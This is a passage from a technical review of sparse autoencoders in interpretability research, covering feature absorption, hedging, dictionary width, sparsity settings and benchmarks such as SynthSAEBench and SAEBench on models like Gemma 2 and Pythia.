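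The guarantees are weak for realistic widths. If concept frequencies fall as the rank to the power −1.5, the number of guaranteed concepts grows only as the cube root of the width, so a thousandfold increase in width guarantees only ten times as many concepts. The researchers regard the bound as loose, and SAEs in their simulations recovered far more concepts than it guarantees.

The theory also predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the decoder directions at width 4,096 had a match above 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. This is consistent with the prediction, but matching directions do not rule out gaps, because a general latent can keep its decoder direction and still stop firing on some of its cases because of absorption. Another limitation is that these SAEs described whole texts rather than single tokens.

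### Absorbing solutions and shared latents

Absorption can arise even without a sparsity penalty. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies a loss that contains only reconstruction error and assumes that concepts are so rare that each nearly always appears alone. The paper considers an encoder that gives each parent concept one latent, which fires on all its sub-concepts. It proves that, for any parent, another encoder can move at least one sub-concept to its own latent while the parent's latent still fires on the rest.

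This construction shows that an absorbing pattern is possible, but not that it has the lowest loss. A second theorem shows how training might stop at such a pattern. It covers patterns that an encoder can produce in which every concept activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several concepts. For each pattern, there is a setting of the encoder and decoder where the error can't be lowered by changing only the decoder, or by changing only the encoder while the same latents keep firing. In the simplest example, one latent responds to two concepts, another is dead, and the total error is 1 although 0 is possible. Changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the error, so training does not necessarily get stuck at these settings.

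*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact penalty at which a different kind of merging, where a parent latent replaces its children, becomes worthwhile. The paper also calls this absorption. In its setup, k children are present at once, and each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus a distinctive part of length r. Each active latent adds a penalty of λ.

- With one latent per child, the error is zero and the penalty is λk.
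- With only the parent latent, the error is r²k and the penalty is λ.

The parent latent is cheaper when λ is at least

r²k / (k − 1)

For r = 0.5, this threshold is 0.50 with two children present and 0.33 with four. With one child present, the objective never favours the parent latent. A high enough penalty can therefore remove specific concepts and keep the general one, the reverse of what happens in the dog and labrador example.

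The theorem compares only these two dictionaries. Mixed dictionaries, which contain the parent and some of the distinctive parts, never beat both, but trained TopK SAEs sometimes learned them on artificial data. Zhang and colleagues also argue that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to r², whatever the number of children, if its smallest level learns the parent direction. Their proof that it does learn this direction needs further assumptions about the data or the training. The corresponding result for Archetypal SAEs, which build decoder directions from averages of real activations, is heuristic.

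Their first test on a real model failed. They had preregistered a measure based on which latent fired most strongly for words in families such as fruit. Its correlation with the estimated threshold was +0.41, but the theory predicted a strongly negative value. They traced the result to differences in family size. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions and fixed its definition before applying it to new families in Pythia-160M, where the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Using new families makes the second result more credible. But the test compares families within existing TopK SAEs, so it does not show that dictionaries change when the penalty crosses the threshold.

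### Concepts that vary continuously

Concepts that lie along a manifold (a curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays) can use up many latents.

On a circle of radius 1, the activations of four latents pointing right, left, up and down have an average L1 norm of 1.27. If the SAE has more latents and uses the two nearest to each point, the average is 1.05 with eight latents and 1.006 with 24. It can never fall below 1. With λ = 0.1, going from four latents to eight reduces the loss by an average of about 0.0055 times the circle's frequency per added latent. A latent for a missing concept reduces the loss by 0.9 times the concept's frequency, so the circle must be about 165 times as frequent as the concept before the added circle latents reduce the loss more. Between eight and 24 latents, it must be roughly 2,900 times as frequent. A circle therefore reaches diminishing returns quickly,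 but a surface with more dimensions takes far more latents to cover equally finely.

The scaling model of Michaud and colleagues, where frequencies fall with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), also shows what this does to rare concepts. Suppose the loss on a concept with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to width. If β is smaller, returns on common concepts diminish so slowly that they keep attracting latents, and the number of concepts covered grows only as

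N^((1+β)/(1+α))

for N latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a thousandfold increase in width would cover about 126 times as many concepts. One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents covered just 3 million concepts.

Whether β can be that small depends on the shape of the concept. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres. When every point was the same distance from the centre, spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and high-dimensional ones could use at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the concept varied in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic and call this result probably the strongest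 argument against the problem.

The encoder probably explains the difference. Stretching a point away from the centre does not change its direction, so with an ideal code, closely spaced latents would reduce the L1 penalty just as much. But in a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a latent fires when one weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold, so it cannot pick out a narrow range of directions at every distance from the centre. A TopK encoder compares latents with each other and might do better, but the experiments on spheres did not include one.

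Evidence from real SAEs is mixed. If an SAE covered circles very finely, many latents would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. For example, 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle are 15° apart, which gives neighbours a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 such latents in some Gemma Scope SAEs, and in the one SAE they examined, the nearest neighbours were all dead. This makes such fine coverage of circles unlikely in those dictionaries, but a surface in many dimensions could use thousands of latents without any two being so close.

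Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including colours, temperatures, years and days of the week. The activations for these concepts formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along one, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model probably uses this structure.

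They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold, and the same group fires everywhere on it.
- In shattering, different latents cover nearly separate regions.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents fire, and no small group is enough.

The researchers trained five types of SAE, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful remaining one at each step. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents that the manifold's dimensions required, which indicates dilution. Some latents were still meaningful. Most SAEs learned latents for the last digit of a year, each of which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

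Real SAEs therefore spend more latents on continuous concepts than they need to. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure whether rare concepts lost their latents as a result, so the scaling model's more serious prediction remains untested.

### Statistics of real concepts and limits of training

These arguments depend on how often concepts occur together, how their strengths vary, and whether one strictly implies another. Some implications are exact, such as "short" beginning with S, but others have exceptions. If "labrador" sometimes appeared without "dog", the absorbing latent would wrongly add a "dog" component in those cases. With λ = 0.1 and the same simplifications as before, full absorption beats two separate latents only if "dog" accompanies "labrador" at least 89% of the time.

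Such figures can't be measured directly because nobody has a list of a language model's concepts. SAE latents can stand in for concepts, but absorption and combination change how often latents fire, so their frequencies may not match those of the underlying concepts. Michaud and colleagues used the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs. Latent frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, and they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own formula, however, the power should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative, outside the range of their model. The estimate therefore can't be used to determine whether rare concepts are being left out.

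Training may also fail to find the optimal dictionary. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. Resetting dead latents during training gave a lower final loss than standard training, so the standard run had not reached the lowest loss possible.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and latent values under certain conditions. Both SAEs must reconstruct their inputs almost perfectly, and latents that are active together must be close to perpendicular. For each latent, there must also be two tokens that share that latent and no other. Separate dog and labrador latents break this last condition, since any two tokens that share "labrador" also share "dog".

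In practice, these conditions are far from met. Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds had an average decoder similarity of 0.81 after matching, and their sets of active latents overlapped by only 40%. Nelson and colleagues also built a version with latents that can take negative values, a term that pushes latents closer to perpendicular when they are active together, and an encoder that refines its output in several steps. On artificial data, separate runs of this version agreed almost completely. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell slightly, to 37.5%. The researchers concluded that the main remaining obstacle for this version was optimisation rather than the encoder's design.

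## Experiments on synthetic data with known concepts

Researchers can count exactly how many concepts an SAE misses in synthetic data, but not in a language model, because they choose the synthetic concepts themselves. They decide each concept's direction, how often it occurs, how strong it is, and which other concepts it occurs with. They make each activation by adding up the directions of the concepts present, train an SAE on millions of these activations, and compare its latents with the concepts they chose. In these experiments, small dictionaries left out some concepts and distorted the latents for the ones they kept.

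### Combined latents in two dimensions

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested whether SAEs learn latents such as "blue square". The experiment used two pairs of concepts, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, and the four combinations were equally common. A tiny network first learned to store the four concepts in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained SAEs on the network's activations, using four latents, an L1 penalty and 25 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength.

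Most of the SAEs learned combinations of colour and shape. When the two always had the same strength, only one of five runs at the main setting found any of the true concepts. When their strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations more cleanly. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the separate concepts, but other runs reached a lower loss with combined latents.

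Commenters on the post objected that combinations may be the right answer for such data. With equal strengths, every activation lies on one of two diagonal lines, so the data doesn't reveal the axes the researchers had in mind. Anders accepted this criticism of the first dataset. The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently, because the activations then fill a square. If strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and reconstruction is nearly perfect, the latent values add up to 0.94 on average for diagonal latents and 1 for latents along the true axes. This 6% difference was apparently enough for the autoencoder to learn combinations.

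In a third version, three-quarters of the inputs contained only one concept. SAEs found the true concepts more often, but not reliably. By the same arithmetic, separate latents have a lower L1 total than combined ones once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single concept. At 75%, the totals are 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for combined ones. The objective therefore favoured the true concepts, but training often failed to find them. Demian Till, whose earlier post had predicted combined latents, noticed a related problem in the first dataset, where few of the SAEs came close to the best solution for their loss. Some of these failures may occur only in very small networks, as Anders reported that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary runs.

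### Too many latents and too few

Anders and colleagues did not vary the SAE's width. Two colours and two shapes are also a special case, because they form as many combinations as concepts. In larger sets, combinations outnumber concepts, and the researchers expected SAEs to find the true concepts when each combination is rare.

The forum post *Broken Latents* (2024) varied the width. In one experiment, an SAE with eight latents was trained on data with four independent concepts, each present in 20% of samples, and it found all four. Of the four spare latents, two died, one duplicated another latent, and one represented two of the concepts together. Those two concepts occurred together by chance in only 4% of samples, so combined latents can appear even when concepts are uncorrelated. Whenever the combined latent fired, the separate latents for the two concepts stayed off.

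Another experiment had 20 concepts and only five latents. The concepts differed in frequency and strength, and omitting one increased the reconstruction error by its frequency times its squared strength. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly the five whose omission would have added the most error, each with a clean latent. This is the best a small dictionary can do, since its only errors come from the 15 concepts it leaves out.

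Once concepts occurred together, each latent no longer represented a single concept. The researchers changed the data so that a concept too weak to get its own latent was present whenever either of two stronger concepts was. The latent for each stronger concept then included part of the weak one. It also included a negative part of the other stronger concept, probably to avoid adding the weak concept twice when both latents fired. This SAE was tied, meaning its encoder and decoder shared weights. Tying had prevented the combined latent in the eight-latent experiment, but it did not prevent mixing when there were too few latents.

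### How mixing lowers the error

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave this kind of mixing its name and reduced it to the smallest possible case, an SAE with one latent and data with two concepts. Take "dog" and "labrador" again, with perpendicular directions and strength 1. Suppose that 30% of samples contain a dog of another breed, 10% contain a labrador, and the rest contain neither. With tied weights, the squared errors are:

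| Direction of the latent | Error on another dog | Error on a labrador | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| "Dog" plus 0.30 of "labrador" | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The second direction gives the lowest error possible with one latent. Squaring the error encourages mixing because one large error adds more to the loss than several small ones. If labradors make up 30% of samples and other dogs 10%, the best latent contains 0.85 units of "labrador" for each unit of "dog", and mixing cuts the average squared error from 0.30 to 0.05.

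A sparsity penalty hardly changes this result. Every labrador is a dog, so the latent would fire on labradors anyway, and adding part of the "labrador" direction does not make it fire more often. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on four kinds of data to see when a penalty does help:

| Relation between the two concepts | What the latent learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty prevent mixing? |
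|---|---|---|
| Independent | The first concept only | No mixing to prevent |
| Second occurs only with the first | The first plus part of the second | No |
| Positively correlated | The first plus part of the second | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | The first minus part of the second | No |

With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both concepts exactly when they were positively or negatively correlated, even with a weak penalty. The concepts were therefore mixed in this experiment because the SAE had too few latents.

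This distortion is easy to overlook because the latent still looks like a latent for dogs. But it responds more strongly to labradors than to other breeds, and turning it up to make a model talk about dogs also pushes the model towards labradors. How much of "labrador" it contains depends on how common labradors are in the SAE's training text, so training the same SAE on different text could produce a different "dog" latent. Hedging makes a small dictionary less accurate even about the concepts it includes, which counts against the hope Bricken and colleagues had in 2023 that it would be a coarse but usable summary of a larger one.

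Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in practically every SAE trained on a language model, because nearly all concepts in language are correlated with others and even very wide dictionaries seem to lack some concepts.

### Signs of hedging in language models

To look for hedging without a list of true concepts, Chanin and colleagues reasoned backwards. If an old latent contains part of a missing concept, giving that concept its own latent should draw the part out. They tested this as follows:

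1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy, add 64 new latents to it, and train both versions on another 250 million tokens.
3. For each old latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the new latents' directions.
5. Subtract the amount that would lie in a space spanned by 64 random directions, and average over all the old latents.

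They called the result the hedging degree and measured it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was above zero for every SAE they tried, with widths from 128 to 65,536, and was far higher at widths of 4,096 or less than at larger ones. The average number of active latents mattered much less, although very low values seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs. L1 SAEs showed less hedging than BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated concepts, as it did in the toy experiment.

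One case study added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control how a web page looks. The old latent that lost the most to it fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that introduces such links. Since "rel" can also introduce other kinds of links, this fits the pattern of a general latent that had included part of a more specific concept.

The decline with width is hard to interpret, because the measure would probably fall even if each latent were mixed with just as many missing concepts. It averages over all the old latents, and 64 new latents can affect only a limited number of them. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. A positive value also shows only that the new latents took over part of what the old ones represented, which would also happen if a broad but accurate latent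 split into narrower ones. The measurements are therefore good evidence that existing latents change when a dictionary grows, but weaker evidence about how much of the change is a correction.

### Hedging compared with absorption

Hedging and absorption can both spoil a general latent such as "dog", but they do so under opposite conditions:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Does the specific concept have a latent? | Yes | No |
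| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Effect on the general latent | The encoder switches it off for special cases; its decoder direction stays correct | The encoder and decoder both include part of the missing concept |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |

The last row's condition for absorption is slightly too strict. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) found that absorption could also occur when one concept usually, but not always, accompanied the other, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. When the concepts varied in relative strength, the general latent sometimes fired weakly on special cases instead of switching off.

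Changing the width alone cannot fix both hedging and absorption, because width affects them in opposite ways. This tradeoff also complicates Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must work as a very small dictionary. The one-latent experiments suggest that those latents will contain parts of more specific concepts.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can also mix concepts when it has a latent for each one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five perpendicular concepts, each present in 40% of samples, so a sample contained two on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. They then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four concepts each took in part of the first concept. When the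 correlation was negative, they took in a negative part instead.

A larger version had 50 concepts with random correlations and about 11 present at a time. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all 50. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, and it affected those for common concepts most.

The cause resembles hedging, but here the SAE has too few active latents per sample rather than too few latents in its dictionary. An SAE limited to five active latents must drop about half of the concepts present. It can recover some of what it drops by mixing parts of correlated concepts into its latents. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that the researchers built from the true directions and limited to the same L0 of 5. With an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as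 the correct dictionary, although the trained latents barely resembled the true concepts.

This undermines the common practice of plotting SAEs' reconstruction against sparsity and preferring whichever reconstructs best at a given L0. When L0 is too low, researchers using this method would reject a perfect dictionary. Many comparisons across widths also hold L0 constant, so a latent that looks mixed or missing may need a higher L0 instead of a larger dictionary. Consistent with this, allowing more active latents in the text-embedding SAEs of Peng and colleagues removed a dip in quality that had seemed to come from width.

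The right L0 is not known in advance for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure for finding it. The measure is based on the idea that a clean latent's direction should be nearly perpendicular to activations that lack its concept, while a mixed latent overlaps with many unrelated activations. They compute the overlap of every latent's direction with every activation in a batch, sort the results, and take a value far enough down the list that it should belong to an inactive latent. In the 50-concept data, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B, it gave about the same L0 as a test of how well individual latents detect labelled concepts. The researchers concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

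The right L0 probably depends on width as well. A dictionary with latents for only a quarter of the concepts should need fewer active latents than one with latents for all of them. Having a single correct L0 also requires that concepts be either present or absent, but a real activation may contain many that are barely present.

### A benchmark with 16,384 concepts

Toy datasets with a few perpendicular concepts leave out most of what makes language models difficult. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger test in *SynthSAEBench*. Its data have 16,384 concepts in only 768 dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. Each sample contains about 34 concepts. Some concepts occur in about 40% of samples and others in only 0.05%. Two-thirds of all the concepts belong to hierarchies, where a child concept can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. The concepts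 also have weak random correlations with one another.

The standard test trains SAEs with 4,096 latents, one for every four concepts, because its designers assume that SAEs for language models are always too narrow. They scored five kinds of SAE on three measures. The first, explained variance, measures how well the SAE reconstructs its input. The second pairs latents with concepts one to one and averages the similarity of their directions. The third treats each latent as a detector for the concept it most resembles and calculates its F1 score.

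Matryoshka SAEs had the best matching scores and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost identically. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed best but did poorly on both measures of recovery. Linear probes trained with the correct labels did better than every kind of SAE, averaging 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts.

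The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 probably exaggerates how wrong the latents' directions are, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. The F1 score measures how accurately each latent detects the concept it matches best, which is the property that hedging damages. It doesn't account for missing concepts, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could score 1 even though at least 12,288 concepts have no latent of their own.

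Two variations on the data show more clearly that reconstruction can improve without better recovery of the true concepts. The first packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so their directions overlapped more. Most SAEs then reconstructed the data less well, as expected. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better but recovered the true concepts less well, apparently because they used the accidental overlaps between directions to fit each activation with the wrong latents. In the second variation, stronger correlations between concepts improved reconstruction for most SAEs but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as would happen if the SAEs mixed correlated concepts.

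A more powerful encoder can avoid this failure. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called BeFOND on the same benchmark. BeFOND revises its estimate of which concepts are present over several steps, without a trained encoder, and evidence for one latent reduces the support for others that overlap with it. It recovered the true directions better than standard SAEs did, and its advantage grew as the directions overlapped more.

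BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates so that, at least in theory, rare and common concepts progress at the same rate near the solution. In ordinary training, a latent for a rare concept improves slowly because few samples involve it. BeFOND detected rare concepts with few misses or false alarms and needed far fewer samples. Rare concepts may therefore be at a disadvantage partly because they are learned slowly, which extra width would not fix. On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND's latents kept improving in quality as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while those of the standard SAEs largely levelled off.

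### When width equals the number of concepts

SynthSAEBench's standard SAEs are deliberately too narrow, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the failure would disappear with enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, since the data satisfy the assumption that concepts are directions. They are right in that a better method might learn 4,096 clean latents, but the same SAEs might also do much better with 16,384.

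Several of the small experiments did give the SAE exactly one latent per concept:

| Concepts and latents | Relation between concepts | Sparsity setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correlated, positively or negatively | Weak L1 penalty | Both recovered |
| 4 | One implies another | L1 penalty | Absorption |
| 5 | One correlated with the other four | L0 of 2 (correct) | All recovered |
| 5 | One correlated with the other four | L0 of 1.8 | Four latents mixed |
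| 50 | Random correlations | L0 of 11 (correct) | All recovered |
| 50 | Random correlations | L0 of 5 | Every latent mixed |

Ordinary correlation between concepts did no harm when there were enough latents and the sparsity was right. Strict implication still did harm, as did a low L0. But the concepts in all of these experiments had perpendicular directions, so the table cannot show whether matching the width to the number of concepts is enough when the directions overlap.

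### The designers choose the statistics

Experiments on synthetic data can prove that a failure is possible and identify its cause, but they cannot show how common it is in a language model. The amount of hedging depends on how strongly concepts are correlated, and the amount of absorption depends on how often one concept implies another. In a synthetic experiment, the researchers choose both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know the right number of concepts, correlations or hierarchy to use, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model.

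Results on synthetic data depend heavily on how often each concept is made to appear. The rarest concepts in SynthSAEBench occur once in 2,000 samples, about 500 times as often as concepts at the limit of what Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covers. By the rule Templeton and colleagues found for that model, 4,096 live latents should cover concepts that appear at least about once in 4,096 tokens. Every concept in the benchmark is more common than that, so the rule would predict a latent for most of the 16,384 concepts, which is impossible with 4,096 latents. The rule must therefore depend on how quickly frequencies fall from common concepts to rare ones, and they fall much more slowly in the benchmark than Zipf's law would suggest for words.

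SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs having strong latents but weak reconstruction, and probes outperforming SAEs. This makes its data more credible, although quite different settings might produce the same patterns. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. David Chanin co-wrote *Feature Hedging*, *Sparse but Wrong*, *SynthSAEBench* and the BeFOND paper, so these studies are likely to share assumptions about what concepts look like.

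The most basic assumption in these experiments is that a list of true concepts exists. Anders and colleagues counted a "blue square" latent as an error because they had generated the data from colours and shapes, but a commenter could call the same latent a success. In a language model, nobody has decided in advance whether "blue square" is one concept or two.

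## Tests with labelled concepts in language models

A few concepts in real language models are almost as easy to check as synthetic ones. One example is whether a word begins with S. Researchers can label thousands of words, train a probe to confirm that the activations contain this information, and see whether an SAE has a latent that tracks it. Much of the evidence that widening a dictionary can make it worse comes from tests of this kind.

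### The first-letter task

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that represent a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The model usually answered correctly, so it must represent the letter somewhere.

The comparison had three steps:

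1. The researchers recorded the model's activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. They used 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing.
2. For each letter, they found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. One or two latents usually stood out clearly. Choosing the latent that best predicted the letter on its own gave nearly the same results.
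3. They compared the latent with the probe on precision (how often the word has the letter when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the word has the letter).

The test covered the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at many levels of sparsity, and none matched the probes. Latents were precise but missed many words at a low L0, while at a high L0 they caught more words but also fired on words starting with other letters. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

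### Why the S latent misses "short"

In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Instead, a different latent fired that responded to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

The "short" latent also encoded the letter S. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the S latent would have.

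To test whether the model relied on this, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the removed latent could change the answer. Removing the "short" latent lowered the relative score by more than 6, while no other latent lowered it by even 0.5. They then took the S direction out of the "short" latent and repeated the test. Removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the earlier effect came from its S component.

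Here the reconstruction keeps the information that "short" begins with S, but the latent for S does not show it.

### Counting absorbed words

A latent can also miss words because its concept has split cleanly between several latents. One SAE at layer 0, for example, had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, which are easy to recognise and work well together. To avoid counting such cases as absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as one of the letter's main latents. The second latent raised the score by about 0.08 for L, while no additional latent raised it by as much as 0.01 for N.

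They then counted a word as absorbed if it met all of these conditions:

- The probe identified the letter correctly, but none of the letter's main latents fired.
- One latent had a larger effect than any other when removed, with a lead of at least 1.0 over the next.
- That latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe identifies:

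absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe identifies correctly

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. One would expect both patterns if absorption occurs because it lets an SAE use one fewer active latent. They also found absorption in SAEs for two other small models, with L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

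Width also affected how well the researchers could change the model's answer. They switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for a random new letter to its usual value. This worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the 65,000-latent ones, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. Even in the best layers, the edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others.

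The absorption rate covers only layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. By about layer 18, the model has already copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect. Absorption may continue in later layers, but this test cannot detect it. Even in the layers it covers, the rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out words where several latents share the letter or where the main latent still fires weakly.

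Absorption is also unusually likely with first letters, because a word always determines its first letter and a language model has many thousands of words that might get their own latents. A concept less closely tied to specific words may lose fewer of its cases, so the rates for letters may not apply to concepts in general.

Still, the same thing can happen to a concept that depends on meaning. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on a four-layer model of simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The larger dictionary can therefore be used to pick out Lily, but finding all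 the female words takes at least two of its latents. In this one selected example, the smaller dictionary has a better latent for female words than the larger one.

### How benchmark scores change with width

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included absorption as one of eight measures in their benchmark, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Their version of the absorption measure works at every layer and also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents.

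Another of their measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts. For example, the classifier might be trained to identify people's professions from examples in which profession always coincides with gender. The researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions in balanced data. The score is high if a few latents contain most of what the SAE represents about gender.

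Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. Setting the latents for one profession to zero should make that profession's classifier less accurate without affecting the others.

For standard SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the trends with width were mixed:

| Measure | What it tests | Trend from 4,000 to 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Improves |
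| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to predict where it fires | Improves |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents miss words that other latents have taken over | Worsens |
| SCR | Whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted concept | Worsens for most types |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept | Little difference |

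Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception to the two declines. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains the declines. If a wide dictionary divides gender among many latents, removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept behind. They also considered a simpler explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller share of a large dictionary, so they repeated the test with 5 to 500 latents removed. Wider standard SAEs still tended to do worse.

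Undertraining may explain some of the decline. Every SAE saw the same amount of text, although Gao and colleagues had found that wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. For SAEs with 16,000 latents, most of the improvement on most measures came in the first tenth of training, but the largest SAEs may have needed longer. Results on the measures that rely on labelled concepts were also quite different for Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling and professions less well.

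### When the concept is known in advance

Absorption matters most to someone who wants a single latent for a concept. Someone with labelled examples can train a classifier on many latents at once, and the classifier can use the latent for "short" when the latent for S fails to fire on that word.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they encoded the activation at the last token and kept the latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them. They trained a logistic regression on these latents and compared it with five ordinary methods trained directly on the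 activations.

Dictionary width made little difference to how well the SAE classifiers performed. They performed better when the SAE had more active latents per token (a higher L0) and when they used more of its latents. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, each at the highest L0 available.

For each task, the researchers selected the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score. They did this first with only the ordinary methods available and then with the SAE classifiers added. Selecting by test score instead would have exaggerated the SAEs' value, because they tried many of them. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

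The researchers expected SAEs to help more when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, because a classifier has less to learn if a latent already represents the concept. They tried training sets as small as two examples, and sets with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE classifiers gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

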